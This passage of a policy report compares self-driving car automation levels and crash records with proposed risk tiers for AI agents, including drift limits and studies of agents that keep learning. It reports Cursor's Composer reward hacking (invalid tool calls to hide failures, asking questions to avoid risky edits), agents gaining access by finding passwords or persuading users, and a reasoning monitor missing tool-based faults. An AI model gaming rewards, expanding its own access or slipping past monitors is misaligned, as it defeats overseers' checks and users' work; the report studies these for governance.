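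A level describes how the manufacturer intends people and software to share the driving. It doesn't measure how well the car drives or how safe it is. A bad Level 4 prototype is still Level 4, even if the company has a test driver supervise it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) notes that cars at any level may have crash-avoidance features, so a Level 0 car with good emergency braking could be safer than a carelessly designed Level 2 car. The levels also don't depend on learning. A car whose maker updates its software every week can be at the same level as one whose software never changes.

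### The crash record

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Uber was developing the car to drive without a person, but a test driver sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and failed to predict her path, partly because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The driver was watching a television programme on a phone. Investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor.

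Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so its driver must watch the road at all times. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, began investigating it in 2021 after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars and sent them software with stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, and 59 crashes in which the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver for five seconds or more. NHTSA immediately opened another inquiry into whether the new software was good enough.

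The best-known crash of a Level 4 robotaxi happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state by itself after something goes wrong, and here the manoeuvre meant to do that injured her further. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and Cruise recalled 950 cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

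Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has a much better crash record. By the end of June 2026, its Level 4 cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death (about 3 instead of about 58).

The company produced those numbers, but independent results are similar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes. Crashes that a person would normally report to the police were down 68% overall, with reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven far less, the rate was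 4% higher than for human drivers.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could not reliably recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). The problem returned in the autumn. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. None caused a collision or injury.

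California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on November 11 by barring Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then paused its freeway rides everywhere else. Its next recall over closed lanes appears to have covered its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, and as of November 30 the only remedy was to keep them off freeways. Waymo's published crash comparison couldn't have settled whether the cars were safe on freeways, because its human benchmarks exclude freeway driving.

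Waymo's cars remained at Level 4 throughout, while the regulator changed where they could drive. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to remove one tool or type of task after a failure, without reclassifying the whole product.

### Whether a higher level meant more danger

The record does not show danger rising steadily with the level of automation. People died in cars that required a human to watch the road, while Waymo's cars, which drive without a human watching, have a low rate of serious crashes. The Tempe car was designed for a high level of automation, but its immediate safeguard was a human supervisor who was bored. IIHS says that the monotony of supervising a Level 2 system can make drivers less attentive and that many drivers trust such systems too much.

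Companies remove the driver only when they think the software is good enough, so the better systems end up at the higher levels. A lower crash rate at those levels therefore doesn't show that removing the driver makes a car safer. Suppose system A makes 10 dangerous errors per million miles and its driver corrects 95% of them, leaving 0.5 crashes. System B has no driver and makes only 0.3 such errors, so it has 0.3 crashes. B crashes less often, but removing A's driver would increase A's crashes twentyfold.

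The cars also drive in different places. Drivers use Autopilot largely on highways, while most of Waymo's record comes from city streets. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars use only roads it has mapped in advance. Waymo chooses where its cars drive and maintains them itself, whereas Tesla sells cars to millions of people who drive them where they like. Uber's car was also an early prototype, while Waymo's fleet has had years of development since.

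A proper comparison would need crashes per mile at each level on similar roads. That isn't possible, because companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. Even Waymo's 271 million miles are too few for a firm conclusion about deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatalities per 100 million miles on all kinds of road, so they would have about three over that distance, and chance could easily change a number that small.

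The same bias is likely to affect data on AI agents. If companies grant the most autonomy to the agents they trust most, autonomous agents may have fewer failures per task than closely supervised ones. A regulator might then wrongly conclude that supervision makes no difference. A better test would run the same agent on the same tasks with different amounts of supervision, which is much easier with software than with cars.

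### The critics and SAE's answers

Some critics object to numbering the levels at all. Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe argued in 2020 that the scale makes progress look like a steady advance towards a self-sufficient car, and obscures how much automated cars depend on roads, remote staff and other people. In the same year, Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga argued in *Communications of the ACM* that regulators who rely on the levels give too little attention to whether people can do the tasks that automation leaves to them.

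SAE regularly responds that the levels are descriptions. They set no safety requirements, and their order doesn't imply that manufacturers should move from one to the next. This is partly fair, but a number from 0 to 5 looks like a score, and people have used it as one. The defence would be weaker for an AI tier scheme, because such a scheme attaches duties to its levels.

Level 3 has attracted the most specific objection. At this level, a person may stop watching the road but has to take over when the car signals. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan pointed out in 2019 that the person may not have enough time to understand the situation and respond. SAE revised the standard in 2021, and SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 first among the changes. The revision also defined terms for remote support, which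 partly answers the complaint about hidden staff, but it didn't make the handover easier for the driver.

SAE also tried to correct public misunderstanding. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) says the revision was partly meant to make clear that cars at Levels 0 to 2 are not autonomous. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report on the standard's first ten years, describes how it began as a set of technical terms and grew to cover people's roles in automated driving. But product names probably influence drivers more than these clarifications do, and a driver who buys something called Autopilot may never read the standard.

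The level depends on the manufacturer's intention, so that intention can also affect which rules apply. Tesla told California's regulators in 2020 that its feature for driving on city streets was Level 2, which kept it outside the state's rules for testing autonomous vehicles. The car could steer itself through a junction, but the driver remained responsible. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, has proposed replacing the levels with a few modes based on who is responsible for safety, including a separate mode for testing.

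An AI company could use the same loophole by adding an approval button to an agent that runs all night and calling the user an approver. A regulator could close it by measuring how many approvals users give per hour, how long they spend on each, and how often they refuse. A user who approves 300 actions in ten minutes averages two seconds on each and provides little supervision.

### How a fleet learns

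Automated cars improve with experience, but an individual car generally doesn't retrain itself on the road. Cars send the company recordings of difficult events, such as sudden braking or a person taking over. Engineers select useful examples, retrain the software on the company's computers, and try the new version in simulation and on test vehicles. They then send an update to the fleet, and the model in each car stays fixed until the next update.

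This arrangement lets thousands of cars benefit from one car's mistake and lets the company test what they will learn, but the cars also share faults. Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, came after two of its robotaxis hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling at an unusual angle. The second robotaxi hit the pickup minutes after the first because it ran the same software, which made the same wrong prediction about how the pickup would move. This is close to a pure novel failure, and no autonomy level would have identified the particular fault in advance.

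A software update may not fix the fault it targets. In late 2025, Waymo sent out new software to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. By then the school bus failure was widely known, as the problem with closed freeway lanes had been since June. Developers can test for a known failure, but Waymo's tests evidently did not catch everything its cars would do on the road.

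Countries that apply United Nations vehicle rules regulate these updates directly. UN Regulation No. 156, which took effect in January 2021, requires a manufacturer to have an approved system for managing software updates. The manufacturer must know which software each car runs and check that an update will work with the car's other parts. It must also determine whether the update affects anything the authorities examined when they approved that type of car and, if so, get further approval before sending the update out. If an installation fails, the car must be able to return to the old version or enter a safe state.

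The United States does not use this approval system. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can require a recall when it finds a safety defect. On November 6, 2026, Waymo finished updating its cars to correct their response to hand signals from police, about two weeks before it filed the recall for that fault. Self-certification allows quick repairs, but the regulator has no routine opportunity to examine an update before it reaches the road.

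Under the UN rule, a manufacturer first checks whether a change affects something that the approval relied on. This is a compromise between testing every change fully and testing none. For an AI agent, a new memory system or permission to make payments might count as such a change, but a new colour scheme would not. The manufacturer may judge this wrongly, because small changes to a neural network can affect behaviour in situations the developer didn't expect. Medical regulators have gone further by approving some planned changes in advance.

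### Which lessons apply to AI agents

An operational design domain carries over well to AI agents. A developer could state which accounts, data and tasks it has tested an agent for, and the software around the agent could refuse anything else. After a failure, the developer or regulator could shrink the domain, then widen it again once the agent passed new tests. Eleven incidents of the same kind in six weeks justified a narrower restriction, and California didn't have to wait for an injury or prove that Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers overall.

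The driving record also suggests that a higher autonomy tier should require different safeguards, not just more of them. The tier for supervised agents should require evidence that the supervisors are paying attention. An unsupervised agent doesn't depend on their attention, but it has to stop safely on its own, so its tier should require evidence that it can. A scheme that treated human approval as sufficient protection would repeat Uber's mistake in Tempe.

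Stopping safely may be harder for an agent than for a car. A car in trouble can often pull over, although the Cruise crash shows that doing so safely depends on correctly identifying what has just happened. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another might leave both unusable. Developers would have to plan a safe stopping point for each task or make every step reversible.

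The statistics transfer less well to AI agents. Cars perform one familiar task, their worst ordinary failures are visible, and researchers can compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers. There is no common unit for comparing a million actions by a coding agent with a million by a payments agent. Many harms from agents may also go unnoticed for months. Regulators would probably need separate records for each kind of work, including near misses and the number of tasks attempted. That number is the equivalent of miles driven, which NHTSA still doesn't require companies to report.

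The driving record provides almost no evidence about whether continual learning is dangerous, because the cars' experience changes their software only through engineers, who produce the next version. An assistant that writes its own notes can change its behavior without that step. Two copies with the same autonomy level and permissions could start the month alike and behave quite differently by the end of it, whereas two Waymos running the same release should not.

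A robotaxi also has no obvious way to give itself permission to use the freeway, but an agent may be able to expand its own access by finding a password in a file, asking another agent to act for it, or persuading a tired user to click "approve". The list of permissions therefore has to be somewhere the agent can't edit it, and whoever enforces it should compare it with what the agent has accessed.

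## The case for combining capability, learning and access

Learning can also change an agent's ability to expand its own access, since the agent may find a password next month that it missed during testing. Because capability, access and learning affect one another, several recent proposals use more than one of them to assign tiers.

The clearest way to combine capability, access and learning is to use each to assess something different. Capability determines how bad a failure could be, and access determines what the system can reach when it fails. How the system learns determines how long a test result stays valid, and so how soon someone has to repeat the test.

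### Ability, reach and time

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three kinds of capability. Absolute capability is everything a system could do with all the resources it needed. Contextual capability is what it can do now, with the access it has. Reachable capability adds what it could do after getting more access by itself. For example, a language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers may be able to find a calculator if it can browse the web. Sharkey and colleagues would increase scrutiny when either ability or access grows, and require an audit before a developer widens a system's access.

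*R-BED* expresses the risk of a failure as a product of three numbers:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of the harm

If a payments agent gets 1 payment in 1,000 wrong, half of those errors get past the bank's checks, and each of those costs £400, the expected loss is 20p a payment (0.001 × 0.5 × £400). Tighter access mostly reduces the chance that an error causes harm and the severity of that harm. Learning can change all three numbers, so an estimate that was right at release may be wrong a month later.

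The effects of the three properties overlap somewhat. A spending limit restricts what the agent can reach and also makes a failure less severe, and a more capable model may fail less often but do more damage when it does. The formula also leaves out deliberate misuse, which R-BED treats separately, because a model that helps a poisoner hasn't necessarily malfunctioned.

Some harms call for a firm limit on access. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), if a possible harm is irreversible and larger than a bank can accept, detecting it afterwards is not enough. The bank should withhold the agent's permission or send the action through a separate process that doesn't use an agent.

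*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) treats an agent's ability as a ceiling on its autonomy and sets the permitted level separately. It describes two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could work at the fourth of the paper's five levels but runs at the third, under supervision, because a bad repair can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of the third level but only gives advice, because engineers can't undo a sizing mistake once the equipment is installed down a well. The company can change either system's permission without reassessing its abilities.

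### Three proposals and their arithmetic

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, use tiers to decide who may have a system. Anyone could use a Tier 1 system, which is for learning, without giving a name. Tier 2 is for research and development, and its users might have to register. Only vetted organisations could use Tier 3. A system gets a tier for its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest of the four decides:

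tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety)

A modestly capable model that controls a power grid would be in Tier 3 because of its field alone. Learning has no scale of its own and counts only at level 4, the top of the autonomy scale, which includes systems that can modify their own deployment.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* gives an agent twelve scores, each from 1 to 3. An agent scores 1 for reach if it can use a single internal system, 2 if it can use several, and 3 if it can use outside systems or cross between domains. It scores 1 for persistence if it has no memory, 2 if it has memory within a session, and 3 if it has long-term memory. An agent is in the top tier if it scores 3 on anything or has the highest of Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels. It can be in the lowest tier only if it scores 1 on everything.

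The average never affects the tier, because twelve scores of 1 always average 1 and an average of 1.5 requires at least one score above 1. ARC is therefore a highest-score rule too, and a strict one. Of the seven typical agents scored as examples, four are in the top tier and none is in the lowest. ARC's creators expect a code-completion tool to be Tier 1, but it scores as Tier 2 because it remembers the session and sees internal code. An assistant that remembered a nut allergy from March to April would be in the top tier, as autonomous vehicles are.

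The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) assigns a system to a tier by counting how many of three properties it has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is strong only in intelligence, which puts it in Tier 1. OpenAI's o3 is also highly general, so it is in Tier 2. A system with all three properties is in Tier 3.

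Tier 1 systems need safety audits before release. For Tier 2, developers must register before training and show that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. For Tier 3, a government must approve the safety plan before training, and the developer must prove mathematically that the system is controllable. Tier 4 bans any model that uses more than 10^27 FLOP in training, or more than 10^20 FLOP per second when running. The ability to learn new tasks counts as part of generality, so a frozen model and one that updates every night could easily get the same score.

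### One coding model in four versions

Consider a coding model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. It is as good as an expert programmer and can handle many other subjects, but it is below OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity. Its developer has four versions:

- The chat assistant answers programming questions and keeps nothing after the conversation ends.
- The agent works alone on a company's code for hours, keeps unlimited notes in readable files, and needs approval before its changes go into the main repository.
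- The updated product suggests edits, and everyone's decisions to accept or reject them change its shared weights each night.
- The internal copy is still in training and runs code on the developer's computers without anyone approving each step.

| Scheme | Chat assistant | Agent | Updated product | Internal copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Below High | Below High | Below High when tested | Below High when tested |
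| EU compute line, 10^25 FLOP | Above | Above | Above | Above |
| California and New York compute line, 10^26 FLOP | Below | Below | Below | Below |
| Learning after release, tiers 1–4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Not covered |
| Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels, 1–5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Toh and Jain, tiers 1–3 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 3 |
| ARC, tiers 1–3 | 2 | 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Future of Life Institute, tiers 0–4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

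Capability and compute triggers treat all four versions alike, although one only answers questions and another runs code unsupervised. The updated product is in the highest tier of the learning scheme but the lowest level of the autonomy scheme. Both placements make sense, because nobody should rely on last month's tests of the product, and it can't do much without a programmer's consent.

The learning tiers start at release, so they don't cover the internal copy, even though training may be changing it faster than any other version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors also examine internal use, and OpenAI now monitors training runs of its most capable models.

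Two entries depend on definitions that the proposals leave open, and a developer would have good reason to argue about both. The agent is in Toh and Jain's Tier 3 if writing notes that it later follows counts as modifying its own deployment. Under ARC, the updated product moves to the top tier if nightly changes to its weights count as long-term memory.

Under the Future of Life Institute's tiers, the developer would have to prove that the agent was controllable, even though it resembles coding products that companies already sell. Today's language models probably can't meet that standard. The institute suggests having AI write programs that people can verify, and releasing those programs instead of the model.

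ARC puts the agent and the internal copy in the same tier, the agent because of its memory and the internal copy because of its autonomy. Both would require outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators. The most important safeguard for the agent is having someone check its notes, while for the internal copy it is isolation from other computers.

Separate labels for capability, learning and access would preserve this information. All four versions would have the same capability label, and so the same protection against theft and misuse. The agent and the internal copy would need limits on what they can change. The updated product would need the most frequent retesting after release, while the chat assistant could usually go without retesting until its next version. Three labels are harder to summarize than a single tier, but engineers could use them to choose safeguards.

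### How long a test result lasts

A drift limit is the most a system's behaviour can change from what was tested before a developer or regulator requires a new test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article lists drift limits among possible responses to continual learning but says that none of them is fully developed.

If the share of harmful requests that a model refuses falls by 0.2 percentage points a day, and the largest acceptable fall is 2 points, the test result stays valid for 10 days.

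That assumes the test measured the refusal rate exactly. In practice, testers try a sample of harmful requests and may be lucky. Suppose the model refused 95% of them and the lowest acceptable rate is 93%. With *n* unrelated requests, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / *n*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no lower than their estimate allows, testers subtract 1.645 standard errors, and the number of days left is:

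days = (allowed fall − margin of error) / daily fall

| Requests in the test | Margin of error, in points | Days the result lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.07 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 4.3 |
| 4,000 | 0.57 | 7.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.36 | 8.2 |

A test of 300 requests is therefore out of date even before the model learns anything. R-BED applies the same principle. A developer must set the limit before the test, and the result counts only if the unfavourable end of its margin of error still meets that limit.

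The requests may also be less varied than they look. If testers write 100 requests and reword each one ten times, the model will tend to get all ten versions right or wrong together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to correct for such groups. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, notes that the corrected error can be more than three times the usual figure. If the error were three times as large, the margin for 1,000 requests would be 3.4 points, more than the whole allowance, and even 10,000 requests would give only 4.6 days.

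No one knows in advance how fast the refusal rate will fall, either. If tests of 1,000 requests found 95% refusals on one day and 93% ten days later, the true fall could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.4 percentage points a day. At 0.4 points a day, the 4.3 days in the table become 2.2.

Refusals may not fall steadily either. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents store lessons from harmless tasks while their weights stayed fixed. The agents became easier to misuse soon after they started, then mostly levelled off without recovering, though safety declined somewhat further in longer runs. If refusals fell by 6 points in a month, the average would be 0.2 points a day, and the 2-point allowance would last ten days. But if 4 of those points were lost in the first two days, the allowance would be gone after about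 one day. Tests on days 1, 3, 10 and 30 would suit such a system better than a test every ten days.

Some systems move up and down without a clear trend. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using reviewers' scores for 2,611 recordings made between March and August 2026. Zara became more reliable overall, but its reliability also changed when the company's records showed no new release. For this kind of movement, uncertainty grows with the square root of time, and an evaluation remains informative for:

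weeks = (*D*² − *P*) / *q*

Here *D* is the size of change that matters, *P* is the variance left after the last evaluation, and *q* is the variance that each week adds. Zhang and Esposito set *D* at 0.20 standard deviations, the largest change they saw around a release. With *P* at about 0.003 and *q* at about 0.0074, the result is five weeks. The estimate is very imprecise (1 to 21 weeks) because there were only 14 batches of recordings and the score moved in a few jumps.

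The possible causes they give are an unrecorded change by the company, an unannounced update from the model's supplier, and a different mix of candidates. None of these requires the agent to learn, so a product with a frozen model also needs a retest date, though learning is a reason to set an earlier one.

Some changes to a system should prompt a new test regardless of the date. R-BED asks developers to list the parts of a system that each result depends on. If a result depends critically on the model, by default a small update to the model calls for a person to review the result, a medium one calls for a retest, and a major one makes the result invalid. This rule could fail for a system that learns every night, because each update might look small while ten together reached the limit on total change, which R-BED leaves each organisation to set.

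Under the aviation standard DO-330, a result becomes invalid after a relevant change unless the applicant shows that it still holds, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). The same rule would be expensive for a developer of an AI system that learns, but it would give the developer a reason to measure drift.

When a system passes its limit, the developer may try to reverse the change, but some of it can remain. In Tallam's experiment, an agent with a cautious self-description scored 2 for decisiveness. After it received a new self-description and stored memories for a period, it scored 7. Restoring the old description lowered the score only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the change remained (3.4/5). The experiment covered just five tasks and one family of models, but developers who reverse a change should probably also restore the earlier memory and then test again.

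### Weights, costs and missing evidence

Any scheme that adds up scores needs a weight for each one. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the product of an agent's impact and autonomy a weight of 0.6 and its access to tools a weight of 0.4. In the paper's example, a read-only agent with 60 tools is in the lowest tier, because tools alone cannot raise an agent's tier under those weights. If the weights were 0.3 and 0.7, with the tier boundaries at the same fractions of the maximum score, the same agent would be in the middle tier. *CORTEX* (2025), another composite score, has six weights that are open to dispute.

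Averaging can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a regulator scores systems from 0 to 1 for safety on capability, access and learning, and weights the three equally. A system that scores 1, 1 and 0 averages 0.67, which is higher than the average for a system that scores 0.6 on all three. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that this can happen with any weighted average in which every weight is positive. It concludes that a score may be used to rank systems that have already met each essential requirement, but shouldn't be used to decide whether they have met them.

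A highest-score rule avoids both problems but tends to put many agents in the top tier. If each of ARC's twelve scores had an independent 10% chance of being a 3, 72% of agents would be in the top tier (1 − 0.9^12). With four scores, the figure would be 34%. The rule can also miss dangerous combinations. ARC gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member, so the tier doesn't rise when an agent that reads a private inbox works with another that sends messages.

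People may disagree about the scores. ARC's creators name subjective scoring as one of its main limitations. In Zhang and Esposito's study, two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than Zara improved in five months. Safety can be even harder to judge. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated the safety of language models' answers about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement.

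Scoring more properties also gives developers more chances to argue a system into a lower tier, though how much this matters depends on how the scores are combined. If they are averaged, winning any one argument helps, but if the highest score sets the tier, a developer has to win the argument over every score that would put the system in the top tier. R-BED classifies a system by the harm it could do before any safeguards, which rules out the common argument that safeguards justify a lower classification. A good safeguard can still justify releasing the system.

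Retesting can take a lot of work. If the results of a 1,000-request test stay valid for 4.3 days, the updated product needs about 84 rounds a year, or 84,000 answers to grade. At two minutes each, that is 2,800 hours of work. An automated grader would greatly reduce those hours, but someone would have to check that it hadn't drifted too. The developer could manage this for one shared model, but with a million private copies it could test only a sample.

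Nobody has shown that combined scores predict harm, which is the most serious problem with using them. ARC's example scores are illustrations, and ExxonMobil's two systems show that a company can use separate ratings, but not that the ratings prevent failures. R-BED's creator says that none of its proposals has been tested empirically and lists seven hypotheses for others to check. In the earlier example of 200 systems, of which 5 will produce a novel failure, a rule that put 72% of systems in the top tier would catch an average of 3.6 of the 5 by chance alone. To find out whether the scores do better than chance, evaluators would have to score many systems before release, without knowing which would fail, and then compare the scores with the failures that occurred.

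Some labels would be easier to test if they were separate. A developer that predicts a test result will hold for ten days can repeat the test on day ten to check. Checking whether capability labels predict the worst harms could take years, and an absence of harm would be hard to interpret because safeguards might have prevented the predicted harm.

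## Whether systems that learn after release fail in new ways

The learning label depends on the claim that systems that keep learning after release fail in ways that fixed systems don't. Researchers can already test this claim. Few products update their weights from live use, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, is the clearest example of weight-based learning in a working product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trains it on customers' reactions, a method Cursor first used for its Tab model.

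Software in the editor records how users respond to Composer's work. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights to make well-received behaviour more likely. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so customers can receive several versions in a day. The short cycle also helps training, because feedback on an old version is a less reliable guide to improving the current one.

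Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and Cursor measured them itself.

Composer also learned two ways to protect its score without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. One involved tool calls, such as commands to read a file. Cursor's training software originally threw out any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, so the failure wouldn't count. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem.

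The other trick was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making edits that looked risky. Any one of these questions would have seemed sensible, since good programmers ask them too. Cursor's monitoring showed that Composer was editing less and less, and engineers changed the reward to stop the decline.

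Reward hacking is an old problem that also occurs in training before release. But these two tricks depended on quirks in Cursor's system, and a tester would have needed to know about those quirks to look for the tricks. That makes them close to novel failures, although they made Composer less useful and did little obvious harm.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but in live training a customer who wanted working code will object, and the company can treat the objection as a bug report. This works for faults that annoy people immediately, but it offers little protection against a security hole in code that otherwise runs well, or against behaviour that users like. Complaints will also become rarer as agents take on longer jobs. Cursor expects some agents to return to their users only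 every few hours.

Comparing each version with the one before it can also miss a slow decline. If Composer's editing rate fell by 0.5% with every version, and the tests could detect only a fall of 1% or more, every version would pass. After 50 versions, or about ten days, the rate would have fallen by 22%. Cursor could catch the decline by also comparing new versions with a fixed older one.

### The same agent with and without learning

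Cursor's account doesn't show how often a frozen Composer would have failed at the same work. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for storage-based learning.

The researchers built a simulated personal assistant with 89 files of email, calendars, health records and other data about a fictional user. The agent first did ordinary tasks and received feedback on whether it had completed them. Its weights stayed fixed, but it could rewrite its standing instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. The researchers then switched learning off and tested the agent's safety on new tasks. They gave the same tasks to a copy that had never learned anything.

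None of the earlier tasks called for anything unsafe. The failures came from lessons that were useful in one setting but harmful in another. For example, one agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

The researchers used software to rewrite the tasks repeatedly, looking for ones where the learning agent failed on safety and its copy did not. In the 720 final tests, the learning agents completed 47.2% of tasks and their copies completed 35.7%. The learning agents failed on safety in 43.9% of tests, and the copies never did. Because the tasks were chosen to produce this difference, the results show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

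A fairer comparison includes all 3,435 task versions that the search tried:

| | Copy failed | Copy stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning agent failed** | 591 | 514 |
| **Learning agent stayed safe** | 242 | 2,088 |

The learning agents failed 32% of the time and the copies 24%. Some of the 514 failures that occurred only with learning were probably due to chance, since the copies also failed 242 times when the learning agents didn't. The difference, 272, is about a quarter of the learning agents' 1,105 failures. That share may be lower in ordinary use, because the search favoured tasks on which learning did harm. The learning agents also got more done in the final tests, and an agent that gets further with a task has more chances to do damage.

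In this experiment, learning would have been a weak reason to put an agent in a stricter tier. The half of the agents that learned accounted for 57% of the failures, while a random half would have accounted for 50% on average. Das and colleagues also chose the kinds of harm in advance, including privacy leaks, invented facts and actions without permission, so the experiment is better evidence about known failures than about new ones.

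In the final tests, agents that changed their tools failed 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for agents that changed their instructions and 37.1% for those that changed their memory. Changing tools led to the most failures even though people can read a tool's code, so being able to inspect what an agent has learned is not enough if nobody checks how it will work in a new setting.

Das and colleagues also tried a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before its answer goes out. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful answers from agents that had changed their instructions or memory, but only 55% from those that had changed their tools, because the reasoning could look harmless while the fault was in the tool. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that as a system keeps learning, a monitor calibrated on the released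 version may raise false alarms about things the system has since learned to do properly, and miss faults that develop later.

### Agents that improve themselves

Safety also declines in experiments where researchers don't search for failures. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested systems before and after several kinds of self-improvement.

| What happened | Mode of learning | Measure | Before | After |
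|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding model practised on problems it had set itself | Weight-based | Refused to write malicious code | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| The same model, after the same practice | Weight-based | Answered harmful requests safely | 66.5% | 60.8% |
| A computer-use agent practised on increasingly hard tasks | Weight-based | Completed unsafe actions | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| A coding agent stored strategies from earlier work | Storage-based | Refused to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
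| Software rearranged the steps a coding agent follows | New workflow, weights fixed | Refused to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The largest fall in percentage points came from stored text, so a rule that covered only weight updates would have missed it. The systems that updated their weights practised by themselves rather than learning from the public, so their results are only indirect evidence about a product like Composer.

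Shao and colleagues found that agents that wrote and reused their own tools behaved unsafely in 65.5% of tests on average. They did not compare these agents with ones that had to write a new tool each time, so the figure doesn't show how much of the problem came from learning. The models were also bad at spotting malicious code in outside software, and the best one refused it only 7.3% of the time. This is mostly a failure to review code carefully, and a frozen model can fail in the same way. Explicitly telling the same model to check for danger raised its refusal rate to 69%.

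The failures developed at different speeds. Safety fell gradually as models retrained themselves over 200 steps. A customer-service agent with a memory behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then suddenly got worse by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and came to associate refunds with good ratings. The exact timing is uncertain because each check used only ten test questions. Zhao and colleagues, who checked their agents every 20 steps, saw most of the damage at the start. A developer can't rely on one testing schedule to catch both early and late failures.

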